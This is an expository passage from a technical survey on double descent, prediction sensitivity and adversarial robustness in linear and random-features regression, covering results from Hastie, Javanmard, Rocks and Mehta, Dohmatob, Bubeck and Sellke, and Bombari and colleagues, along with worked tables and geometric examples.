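An exact expression for the adversarial error comes from Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. If R is the ordinary test error, including the noise, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of ε, the average squared error under attack is

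R + ε²‖β̂‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖β̂‖√R.

The table gives values for ‖β∗‖² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.5.

| γ = p/n | Excess error | Squared prediction sensitivity, ‖β̂‖² | Adversarial error, label held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 5.59 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 3.41 | 6.18 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.52 |

Excess error and prediction sensitivity peak together because they contain the same noise term, which diverges at γ = 1. Past this threshold, their other terms move in opposite directions. As γ grows, the fit captures a smaller share of the true coefficients, which reduces ‖β̂‖² and adds to the error. With these numbers, the excess error has a local minimum at γ = 2. It then rises towards 1, the excess error of a model that predicts zero for every input, while prediction sensitivity falls towards zero.

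Hastie and colleagues show that this local minimum exists only if ‖β∗‖² is larger than the noise variance. With a weaker signal, the error keeps falling past the threshold, down to that of a model that always predicts zero. They also find that when the model is missing features and the signal is strong enough, the lowest overall error can lie past the threshold. In that case, additional features take part of the signal out of e, which leaves a smaller e to magnify.

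Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, ordinary error rises but adversarial error falls from 1.88 to 1.52. This apparent gain in robustness depends on holding the label fixed while the input moves. At γ = 10, the model has lost most of its response to its inputs, including the response it should have. If the true answer moves with the input, the average squared error under attack, excluding label noise, is always (1 + ε² + 2√(2/π)ε) times the excess error. For ε = 0.5 this factor is 2.05, so the error under attack rises from 1.54 at γ = 2 to 1.90 at γ = 10.

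A single multiple works at every γ because excess error and squared error sensitivity are the same number here. Excess error is the average of (x·(β̂ − β∗))² over test inputs. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, this average is ‖β̂ − β∗‖², the squared error sensitivity. With other inputs, excess error weights the squared coefficient error in each direction by the variance of the test inputs along it. A coefficient error of 10 in a direction with variance 0.0001 adds only 0.01 to the excess error but 100 to the squared error sensitivity. A model can therefore combine low excess error with high error sensitivity only when the data are anisotropic. This can happen in benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

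### What ridge regularization does to both peaks

If fitted label errors cause both peaks, then removing the errors or limiting their magnification should flatten both. Setting τ² = 0 in the formulas removes the errors. The excess error is then zero below the threshold and 1 − 1/γ above it, and ‖β̂‖² is 1 below and 1/γ above, so neither curve has a peak.

Ridge regularization limits the magnification. A penalty λ‖β‖² replaces the factor 1/σᵣ with σᵣ/(σᵣ² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). With λ = 1, the factor falls from 10 to 0.099 for a direction with σᵣ = 0.1, but only from 0.1 to 0.099 for one with σᵣ = 10.

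Hastie and colleagues derive the best penalty for isotropic data. In the notation used here it is λ = pτ²/‖β∗‖², or p/4 in the example. Near the threshold it changes both quantities a great deal:

| γ = p/n | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty | ‖β̂‖², no penalty | ‖β̂‖², best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 3.25 | 0.65 |
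| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 | 3.41 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

With the best penalty, raising γ steadily increases the error and reduces the coefficient length. At γ = 10 the penalty hardly affects the error, because none of the non-zero singular values is small.

A modeller does not know τ² or ‖β∗‖² and so cannot calculate this penalty directly, but Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large n and p, leave-one-out cross-validation (testing each example on a model fitted to all the others) chooses a penalty that does equally well. They also find that when the model is missing features, tuned ridge regression has its lowest error at around γ = 1, where the unpenalized fit has its highest.

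Ridge regression shrinks every direction to some extent, so its effect alone does not prove that the weakly sampled directions are the cause. The cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues applied is better evidence because it leaves the well-sampled directions unchanged.

### What adversarial training does to them

Adversarial training fits the model to training inputs that an attacker has already perturbed as harmfully as the budget allows. For linear regression with a Euclidean budget ε, it minimizes

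Σᵢ (|yᵢ − xᵢ·β| + ε‖β‖)².

Javanmard and colleagues derived the exact behaviour of adversarial training for isotropic Gaussian data and found that the double descent curve remains. Ridge regression flattens the peak by penalising the coefficient length, but adversarial training does not, even though the coefficient length also appears in this objective. For small ε the peak in ordinary test error stays near p = n, and as ε grows it moves to larger values of p/n. Their simulations showed the same shift.

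A theorem by Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, helps explain why. When there are more features than examples and the training inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training with any budget up to some threshold returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator, so it leaves the coefficients unchanged.

A single training example shows how this happens. If the input has length 1 and the label is 1, the best coefficient vector points along the input, so we only need to choose its length b. Adversarial training minimizes |1 − b| + ε|b|. Raising b from 0 to 1 reduces the first term by 1 and increases the second by ε. The best b is therefore 1, which fits the example exactly, when ε is below 1, and it jumps to 0 when ε exceeds 1. Ridge regression instead gives b = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as the penalty λ grows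 and equals 1 only when λ is zero.

In general, the threshold budget depends on the singular values. For a Euclidean budget, it equals ‖β̂‖ divided by n times the largest absolute entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Near p = n, a small singular value σ enlarges ‖β̂‖ in proportion to 1/σ and (XXᵀ)⁻¹y in proportion to 1/σ², so the threshold is very small. In simulations with 60 examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold grows with p/n. A fixed ε is therefore above the threshold near p = n, where adversarial training shrinks the coefficients and suppresses the old peak. At larger p/n, the threshold rises above ε and the model fits the training data exactly again. A larger ε requires a larger p/n for this to happen, which matches the moving peak that Javanmard and colleagues observed.

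Ribeiro and colleagues show that, above the threshold budget, adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression when the budget is Euclidean and much like the lasso when the budget limits the change to each coordinate. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. A large enough adversarial budget makes every coefficient zero. On genetic data from wheat, with 1,000 features, the tuned lasso and tuned per-coordinate adversarial training clearly beat the corresponding unpenalized interpolator. With up to 16,000 features, the differences largely disappeared.

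The kind of attack budget also affects how much robustness an overparameterized model gains. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a fit with minimal Euclidean length can become more vulnerable to per-coordinate attacks as the number of features grows. In the isotropic example, the sum of the absolute coefficients falls after the peak and then levels off. With 100 training examples and roughly normally distributed coefficients, the sum is about 15.5 at γ = 1.1, 9.8 at γ = 2 and 9.0 at γ = 10. Over the same range, the Euclidean length falls from 1.85 to 0.36.

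Adversarial training can also lower ordinary test error. Javanmard and colleagues found that small and moderate budgets lowered it when there were fewer examples than features, most strongly near the threshold. With ten examples per feature, the benefit almost vanished, and larger budgets increased the error. This fits the account based on weakly sampled directions, since shrinking the coefficients helps most where noise has inflated them.

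Another result in the same paper seems to count against this account, but it depends on how the paper defines adversarial error. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no linear model can minimize ordinary and adversarial error at once, and that the best compromises are shrunken copies of the true coefficients. No coefficient is badly determined in that limit, so noise cannot cause the conflict. It arises because their definition holds the label fixed when the input is perturbed, so even a correct response to the perturbation counts as an error. If the true answer changes with the input, the true coefficients minimize both errors.

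### The same peak in recent work on other models

Meyer and colleagues study quantum extreme learning machines, in which a fixed quantum circuit produces the features and training adjusts only a linear readout. Real circuits produce correlated features. Meyer and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error that, past the threshold, grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Each feature is an average over a limited number of quantum measurements, so it contains random noise. Noise in the labels raises the peak, but this independent noise in the features adds a positive amount to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, much as a ridge penalty would. It therefore gives every direction some minimum spread and can guarantee that the peak stays at its usual place.

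Test error does not always become low past the interpolation peak. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted training images, which is a regression problem. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) combined an exact analysis of random-features models with experiments on image networks trained on photographs of faces. With n training images and m noisy copies of each, they found the peak where the number of parameters is of order nm rather than n. Past the peak, the variance fell as it does in ordinary regression, but the bias kept growing because the model was memorizing its training images. Test error settled at a plateau above its earlier minimum. A ridge penalty in the theory, and early stopping in the experiments, removed both the peak and the plateau.

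Perhaps the closest parallel is the reconstruction of ocean temperatures in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026). The paper approximates weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 points, as combinations of 100 typical patterns. It then estimates the strengths of these patterns from up to 200 sensors. The sensor readings correspond to the labels in a linear model, and the patterns correspond to the features.

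Klishin and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four choices: chosen or random sensor positions, full maps or maps containing only the model's 100 patterns, noisy or exact readings, and a regularized or unregularized fit. Without regularization, error could spike at around 100 sensors, and sometimes earlier, when the readings contained noise or patterns missing from the model. Regularization removed this spike in every case. When the readings contained neither noise nor missing patterns, the unregularized fit reconstructed the maps perfectly from 100 or more sensors.

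Klishin and colleagues describe the spike as a contaminating signal entering an amplifier. The signal corresponds to e in the regression formula, and the amplifier to 1/σᵣ. They also note that many methods in their field deliberately use as many sensors as patterns, which is the number that gives the highest error. Using fewer sensors and a regularized fit gave a lower error with less computation.

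## The geometry of regression on random features

A model built on random features can have a peak in test error even when every training label is correct. In 2021, Rocks and Mehta explained this peak geometrically and used the same geometry to distinguish input perturbations that change the prediction from those that don't. They start by rewriting the model's prediction for one input as the correct answer for a different input.

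### The input that the prediction fits

X now holds the raw training inputs, with one row of d coordinates per example, and Z holds the p features computed from each. The random weight vectors, written θⱼ earlier, are now the columns of a matrix W, so that θ can stand for an angle.

The minimum-norm fit has coefficients Z⁺y, so its prediction for an input x with features z(x) is z(x)·Z⁺y. Suppose the features are linear, z(x) = Wᵀx, and the labels are correct, y = Xβ∗. Then

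ŷ(x) = x·(WZ⁺Xβ∗) = (P_f x)·β∗, where P_f = (WZ⁺X)ᵀ.

The vector x̂ = P_f x has d coordinates, like x. With clean labels, the model's prediction for x is the true answer for x̂, so its error is (x̂ − x)·β∗. The model therefore errs only because P_f moves its inputs. P_f depends on the training inputs and the random weights, but not on the labels.

Every least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and x̂ is the same weighted sum of the training inputs. For example, if the prediction is 0.5y₁ + 2y₂, then x̂ is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂.

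### Orthogonal and oblique projections

With plain inputs, W is the identity matrix and P_f becomes X⁺X, the projection P from the earlier sections. P is an orthogonal projection, because the component it removes from a vector is perpendicular to the component it keeps.

With random linear features, Z = XW and

P_f = Xᵀ(WᵀXᵀ)⁺Wᵀ.

P_f is still a projection because every pseudoinverse satisfies A⁺AA⁺ = A⁺, so applying P_f twice has the same effect as applying it once. But P_f is generally not symmetric, so it projects x obliquely onto the span of the training inputs, and x̂ can be much longer than x.

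The singular value decomposition of P_f shows how much longer. Write

P_f = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ.

The aᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the span of the training inputs. The bᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the span of the columns of W, which contains the input directions that the features can express. P_f takes the component of x along bᵢ, multiplies it by sᵢ and turns it into a component along aᵢ. Putting this sum into P_f² = P_f and comparing terms gives sᵢsᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) = sᵢ, so bᵢ·aᵢ = 1/sᵢ. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Therefore

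sᵢ = 1/cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between a direction the model can express, bᵢ, and the training-data direction that the fit pairs with it, aᵢ. If all these angles are zero, the projection is orthogonal. As one of them approaches 90°, its stretching factor grows without limit.

### A case with two input coordinates

The true coefficients are again (1, 0), so the correct label is the first coordinate and the second is irrelevant. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the correct label 1. The model has one random linear feature, z = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, which is the input's component along a direction at angle θ to the training input.

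On the training example this feature equals cos θ, so fitting the label 1 requires a coefficient of 1/cos θ. The prediction is then x₁ + x₂ tan θ.

| Angle θ | Stretching factor 1/cos θ | Fitted prediction | Error from shifting x₂ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 1.2 | x₁ + 0.7x₂ | 0.07 |
| 60° | 2 | x₁ + 1.7x₂ | 0.17 |
| 89° | 57.3 | x₁ + 57.3x₂ | 5.7 |

The 35° row is the earlier example of a random value frozen inside a feature.

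For the input (0, 1), whose true label is 0, x̂ is (tan θ, 0). To find this point geometrically, we draw a line through (0, 1) at right angles to b, the direction that the feature measures, and extend it to the horizontal axis, which is the span of the training data. When θ is 60°, the line meets the axis at (1.7, 0). When θ is 89°, the line is almost parallel to the axis and doesn't meet it until (57.3, 0).

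The training label is correct, but the fit magnifies part of it by the same mechanism that magnifies label noise. The feature matrix has a single singular value, cos θ, and the fit divides by it. The feature can express only the part of the true function along b, which contributes cos²θ to the training label, or 0.0003 at 89°. The remaining 0.9997 comes from the direction that the feature cannot express, so it acts as a label error, and the fit multiplies it by 57.3. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, describe this effect as a biased model interpreting signal as noise.

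This example has as many features as training examples, so it is at the interpolation threshold. If the feature's direction is uniformly random, θ exceeds 89° about once in 90 draws. Such draws are rare, but the average of tan²θ, which is the average squared error sensitivity, is infinite.

Adding features reduces the angle θ. Suppose the first feature is at 89° and a second is at 30° on the same side. The minimum-norm fit gives each feature a coefficient proportional to its value on the training example, so the first feature's coefficient drops from 57.3 to 0.02. The prediction becomes x₁ + 0.6x₂, and θ falls to 31°. A third feature, at 40° on the other side, changes the prediction to x₁ − 0.03x₂ and reduces θ to 2°. With many random features, the second coordinate's effects on them mostly cancel in the prediction.

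Adding training examples to the one-feature model also reduces the angle θ. When (0, 1) is added with its correct label, 0, the data spread equally in both directions and θ falls to zero. The model then predicts 0.0003x₁ + 0.017x₂. The stretching is gone, but the model hardly responds to x₁, which its output should match exactly.

### When linear features have a peak without label noise

In plain regression with correct labels, test error has no peak, as the formulas for isotropic data showed. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, derive the error when a random matrix W stands between the inputs and the fit. Their inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, and the results are exact when n, p and d are all large. With correct linear labels, the error as a fraction of the label variance is

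- n(d − p)/(d(n − p)) when p is the smallest of the three numbers;
- p(d − n)/(d(p − n)) when n is the smallest;
- zero when d is the smallest.

Swapping n and p turns each of the first two formulas into the other. Too few examples and too few features are therefore equally harmful in this model.

The table compares two fixed input dimensions with plain regression, where adding a feature also adds an input dimension. A model that always predicts zero would score 1.

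| p/n | Random features, d = 4n | Random features, d = n/2 | Plain regression, d = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 8.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.90 |

So random weights alone do not cause a peak. With linear features and clean labels, a peak also requires the inputs to have more dimensions than there are training examples. If d is smaller than n, the training inputs span the whole input space, and once p reaches d the features span it too. P_f is then the identity matrix and every prediction is correct. No peak appears at p = n, because XW has rank d and its remaining singular values are exactly zero rather than small.

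When d = 4n, the error starts rising with the first feature, so this curve lacks the initial descent of textbook double descent. Most of the rise comes from variance, which is how much predictions vary across training sets. At p/n = 0.9, the directions that the features cannot express contribute a squared bias of 0.775, and variance contributes the other 6.975.

Rocks and Mehta also found a case in which the test error stays finite despite a small singular value. When p = d and both are below n, W is square and has a singular value near zero, so ZᵀZ has an eigenvalue near zero. But W transforms both the training and test inputs, so a combination of features that barely varies in training also barely varies in testing. In the three-factor formula, this means that when σᵣ is tiny, the extent of the test features along vᵣ is equally tiny.

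Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, Bach (2023) proves that a double descent curve appears for a fixed prediction problem as the number of random projections grows. One of his examples has 200 observations in 400 dimensions with unequal variances.

### Nonlinear features and the simulation

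Most random-features models apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta split each nonlinear feature into a constant, a linear part Wᵀx and a remainder. For Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, the remainder behaves like independent noise. For the ReLU, the variance of this noise is 1 − 2/π times the variance of the linear part, or about 36%.

The definition P_f = (WZ⁺X)ᵀ still works, but it now covers only the model's response to the linear part of the features. The full prediction is x̂·β∗ plus a term for the remainder and for any errors in the labels. P_f is also no longer an exact projection, which is why the 2021 paper calls it a "noisy" oblique projector. With linear features, the second step of the construction leaves at exactly 90° to bᵢ. Nonlinearity turns that step by a further angle δφᵢ, and the stretching factor becomes

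cos δφᵢ / cos(θᵢ + δφᵢ).

For θ = 60° and δφ = 10°, this is 2.9 instead of 2. x̂ may differ from x even when the training inputs span the whole space and the features can express every direction.

Rocks and Mehta simulated this model with 512 training examples, 128 input coordinates and a varying number of ReLU features. The true function was linear, the labels had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁸ left the fit almost unregularized. They averaged at least 500 runs for each point on the curves.

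They measured both the ordinary test error and the geometric error ((x̂ − x)·β∗)², which leaves out the effect of label noise. Both peaked sharply at p = n. They divided the geometric error into bias and variance by comparing models fitted to different training sets. The variance produced the peak. The bias fell steadily as features were added, which left the error lower past the threshold than before it. The angle θ for the largest stretching factor approached 90° at the threshold and was smaller on both sides. At the threshold, δφ approached zero, so P_f was nearly a true oblique projection where it stretched most.

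The simulation has fewer input dimensions than examples. In this setting, linear features have no peak without label noise, so the simulation's peak comes from the nonlinear remainder. As Rocks and Mehta explained in 2022, the remainder raises Z to full rank when p = n, even though XW has a lower rank, and so creates small singular values where linear features would have zeros. With noisy labels and p > n, linear features also have a second peak at d = n, which the ReLU's remainder removes much as a ridge penalty would.

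Theorists have disagreed about whether bias also diverges at the threshold, partly because they define it differently. *Memorizing without overfitting* averages only over training sets and keeps W fixed, so the bias it measures is that of a single model. Averaging the predictions over W as well gives the bias of an ensemble. In *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) also find a variance with a single peak and a bias that falls steadily, using stochastic gradient descent and without assuming Gaussian inputs.

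### "Adversarial" and "invariant" directions

A perturbation orthogonal to every bᵢ does not change x̂. Rocks and Mehta call such directions "invariant" and those in the span of the bᵢ "adversarial". A perturbation in an invariant direction does not change the prediction when the features are linear, but with ReLU features it can still change the prediction slightly through the nonlinear remainder.

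To test this division, they took a ReLU model with 512 training examples, 614 input coordinates (1.2 times the number of examples) and 1,536 features (three times the number). They drew 200 random vectors, split each into its adversarial and invariant parts, and rescaled both parts to the same length. Then they moved one test input by 0.01 along each part and recorded how fast the prediction and the true label changed.

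Along the adversarial directions, the prediction tended to change when the true label changed, while along the invariant directions, changes in the prediction were uncorrelated with changes in the true label.

These results do not show adversarial vulnerability in the usual sense, where a perturbation changes the prediction but not the true output. The paper classifies directions as adversarial or invariant by how perturbations along them affect the prediction, not the error. Even for a perfect model, with clean labels and P_f equal to the identity matrix, every direction would count as adversarial.

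The paper's abstract calls adversarial perturbations "a generic feature of biased models". The bias comes from the invariant directions, along which the model does not respond. In the test, these directions arose from having too few examples. The 1,536 features can express all 614 input directions, but 512 examples can determine at most 512 of them. The other 102 are unseen directions in the sense used earlier.

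The error formulas for linear features allow a more direct comparison of invariant and adversarial directions. The measure is the average squared error caused by a random step of fixed length, divided by the average squared change in the true answer. For an invariant direction this is 1, because the true answer changes and the prediction does not. For an adversarial direction with clean labels, it is (d − n)/(p − n) when n is the smallest of n, p and d. The table uses the test's proportions, d = 1.2n, and its last column adds label noise at the simulation's signal-to-noise ratio of 10.

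| p/n | Invariant direction | Adversarial direction, clean labels | Adversarial direction, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

At p/n = 3, where Rocks and Mehta ran their test, a random step in an invariant direction does more harm than one in an adversarial direction. The formulas also predict the correlation they saw between predicted and true changes along adversarial directions. With linear features at this ratio, it would be about 0.95 with clean labels and 0.75 with noisy ones. ReLU features would give somewhat different numbers.

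An attacker would choose the worst direction in each group instead of a random one, and the test with random perturbations could not have detected the effect of that choice. The choice gains the attacker more in the adversarial group, which has 512 directions whose errors can be combined, than in the invariant group, which has 102. For linear features at p/n = 3 with noisy labels, the error sensitivity is 0.80 times ‖β∗‖ in the worst adversarial direction and 0.41 times ‖β∗‖ in the worst invariant direction. With clean labels, the adversarial value falls to 0.29, below the invariant value, which is still 0.41.

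Near the threshold, the geometry produces adversarial examples in the usual sense. In the two-coordinate model at θ = 89°, a step of 0.1 along b changes the prediction by 5.7 and the true answer by 0.002. The same happens with more coordinates. When θᵢ is close to 90°, a step along bᵢ changes the prediction by (aᵢ·β∗)/cos θᵢ and the true answer by bᵢ·β∗. Because aᵢ and bᵢ are nearly perpendicular, knowing one change is little help in predicting the other. A perturbation test at p = n would have demonstrated this much better than the one at p = 3n.

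Even there, an ordinary test would reveal the problem, because the inputs in these models are isotropic, so test error rises with error sensitivity.

The operator P_f also does not fully describe how a ReLU model responds to a small step, because it leaves out the slopes of the features' nonlinear remainders. Measuring the full sensitivity requires theorems about the gradient of the prediction itself. Rocks and Mehta leave open whether their picture extends to classification or to deep networks, and their 2022 paper extends the analysis of test error but does not revisit perturbations.

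## How sensitive random-features models are as width and data grow

With nonlinear features, the gradient of the prediction varies across inputs. Some theorists average it over inputs, some bound it at a typical input, and others take its maximum over all inputs. These choices explain part of their apparent disagreement about whether extra features make a model less sensitive.

### Fitting noise sets a minimum sensitivity

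Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, uses the average. His inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and he defines the sensitivity of a model f as

S(f) = √(average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over inputs x),

where the gradient counts only movement along the sphere. For a linear model, S(f) is the coefficient length times √(1 − 1/d), so it is almost the same as prediction sensitivity. Dohmatob prefers the average to the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, because a function can be very steep in a region that inputs almost never reach.

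His main result is a lower bound. Let E∗ be the best possible test error and Ê the model's training error. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

S(f) ≥ (E∗ − Ê)√n.

No model has a test error below E∗, so if the training error Ê is lower than E∗, the two errors differ by at least E∗ − Ê. A standard result limits this difference to about r/√n for all linear models whose coefficient vectors have length r or less. A linear model with training error Ê must therefore have a coefficient vector of length at least about (E∗ − Ê)√n.

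The same bound holds for random-features models when p grows in proportion to d, and for infinitely many features when n is below d. Here the first part of the proof shows only that the output weights are large. To show that the prediction is also steep, Dohmatob uses the fact that a function on a high-dimensional sphere has an average squared gradient of at least about d times its variance. He also proves that the minimum-norm interpolator's sensitivity is of the same order as the bound, except at p = n, where the sensitivity diverges.

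The bound depends on label noise. With noise of variance 0.25 and an exact fit, it is 2.5 for 100 examples and 25 for 10,000. The bound is uninformative when there is no noise, because E∗ is then zero, and when training stops once the training error has fallen to the noise level.

The growth with √n also depends on the scale of the inputs. In the isotropic examples of earlier sections, inputs had length about √d, and at d = 2n the noise added τ² to ‖β̂‖² for any n. Shrinking the inputs to length 1 multiplies the coefficients by √d, so the same noise adds 2τ²n to ‖β̂‖².

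In Dohmatob's main example, the true function is linear with a coefficient vector of length at most 1, so a sensitivity of order √n is nearly all error. But such a function hardly varies over the sphere. In 300 dimensions its variance is at most 1/300, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, at least 12 times as large. The models in his experiments were therefore fitting labels that were mostly noise.

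### Several descents in sensitivity

In one of these experiments, Dohmatob fitted random-features models with d = 300 and p = 600 to training sets of up to 1,200 examples. He repeated each fit with new data and new random weights, and estimated the average gradient at 500 test inputs. As the training set grew, sensitivity rose and fell in the same pattern as test error, with more than one peak for some activation functions. He calls this multiple descent in robustness.

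Dohmatob's theorem places a peak at n = p = 600 for the ReLU, the absolute value and two smooth S-shaped functions, tanh and erf. The S-shaped functions had a second peak, which theory would place at n = d = 300. Dohmatob's description of the plots swaps the two thresholds, which conflicts with his theorem. The second peak is the one that Rocks and Mehta found for linear features with noisy labels. The nonlinear remainder of tanh suppresses this peak much less than the ReLU's does, because for an input of variance 1 its variance is only about 7.5% of the linear part's, about a fifth of the corresponding ratio for the ReLU.

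Dohmatob also tested the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, the linear approximation that describes lazy training. His version uses only the gradients for the first-layer weights, so a network with k hidden neurons and d inputs has kd features. With d = 50 and k = 40, sensitivity peaked at n = kd = 2,000 training samples for every activation function. He reports another peak at n = k = 40 for tanh and erf, but his sample sizes were 100 apart and could hardly have located it.

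More label noise raised the peaks in both kinds of model, while ridge penalties lowered sensitivity and removed the peaks. Dohmatob suggests that a badly conditioned kernel matrix causes the peaks. This is the n × n matrix ZZᵀ of dot products between the training examples' features, and it is badly conditioned when Z has small singular values. For random features, he proves that sensitivity is proportional to the length of the output weights, which diverges at n = p. So sensitivity does follow the double descent curve when the features are random and nonlinear, at least where the labels are noisy.

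### The law of robustness

These experiments varied the number of examples. The best-known result on varying the number of parameters is the law of robustness, which began as a conjecture. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) proposed that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits n generic data points in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). If so, fitting the data smoothly would take about n neurons, although about n/d are enough to fit them at all.

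Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any type of model with p parameters of moderate size. Their inputs have a length of about 1, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². If the training error is at most σ² − ε, then, up to logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p).

A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting alone.

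The proof is a counting argument with random labels, each +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average at almost every input, so it rarely takes both values. The probability that a given function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to fit.

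This condition is necessary for smoothness but doesn't guarantee it, and a smooth fit may not be useful. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by placing a bump of height yᵢ around each training input. The inputs are far apart, so the bumps are gentle and don't overlap. But the function is zero almost everywhere else, so it doesn't generalize to new inputs. Similar constructions have an exponentially small average gradient, which is why the law concerns the steepest slope. Dohmatob's bound for infinitely many features avoids this case by assuming that the features respond partly linearly to the input.

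Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, in a discussion that they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. The comparison relies on the law's scaling with a constant near 1, which no one has proved. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root, close to the original factor. For Lip(f) = 1 and ε = 1, this rules out at most models with fewer than nd/262,000 parameters, which is about 180 parameters for MNIST even if all 784 pixels count as dimensions.

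Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends laws of robustness to inputs without the concentration property used in the proof. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the original two-layer conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor and with no limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that such a limit is necessary for three-layer networks.

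### Why width does not remove the sensitivity

When p is much larger than nd, the law's lower bound falls below 1 and no longer restricts the model. This leaves open whether very wide random-features models are robust. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that they are not, by their definition. They measure sensitivity at a test input z as

‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖.

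Changing an input by 1% of its length changes the prediction by up to about 1% of this number. Multiplying by ‖z‖ makes the measure independent of the input's units. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow.

Their theorem applies when p is far larger than both n and d, and n is well below d^(3/2). It also requires noisy labels and a smooth activation function whose slope does not average to zero over normally distributed inputs. Under these conditions, the sensitivity at a typical test input is at least of order n^(1/6), however many features the model has.

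The gradient at z is a matrix A(z) times the list of labels. Because the noise in the labels is independent of everything else, nothing cancels its contribution to the gradient. That contribution is at least about half the noise's standard deviation times ‖z‖ times the size of A(z). A(z) is the product of two matrices. One compares the features' slopes at z with their values on the training inputs, and Bombari and colleagues show that its size grows in proportion to p. The other, the inverse of the kernel matrix ZZᵀ, shrinks in proportion to 1/p, so p cancels and adding features leaves the size of A(z) about the same.

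When n is at least d, the remaining quantity is of order d/√n times the noise, minus a correction of order √(n/d). Requiring n to be well below d^(3/2) keeps the correction smaller than the main term and makes d/√n larger than n^(1/6). For a fixed d, however, d/√n falls as n increases, so the theorem does not imply that giving a particular model more data makes it more sensitive.

The definition of robustness is also so demanding that a model that predicts every answer correctly can fail to meet it. Suppose the truth is linear, with outputs of typical size 1. Inputs in the theorem have length √d, so the true coefficients have length 1 and the true function has a sensitivity of √d. With a million examples, n^(1/6) is 10, and the theorem needs d to be well above 10,000, so the true function's sensitivity would be above 100. The theorem shows that fitting noise makes wide models respond to their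 inputs, but not that they respond more than they should.

Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 400, 800 or 1,600 examples agreed with the theorem. With tanh features, sensitivity levelled off as p increased. The choice of activation function also clearly affected sensitivity on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How even activation functions avoid it

An even activation function, such as φ(u) = u², has the same value at u and −u, so its slopes at those two points average to zero. In the same simulations, random-features models with this activation were much less sensitive than those with tanh, and their sensitivity kept falling as p increased.

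For the NTK model with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues prove that sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a factor of log k, when the number of neurons k is at least of order n and at most of order d. The network contains each neuron twice with opposite signs, so p = 2kd and the initial prediction is zero. Earlier work, including a paper by Dohmatob and Bietti, had found that sensitivity from a non-zero initial prediction remains after training. The bound falls at the same rate as the minimum set by the law of robustness and does not require label noise.

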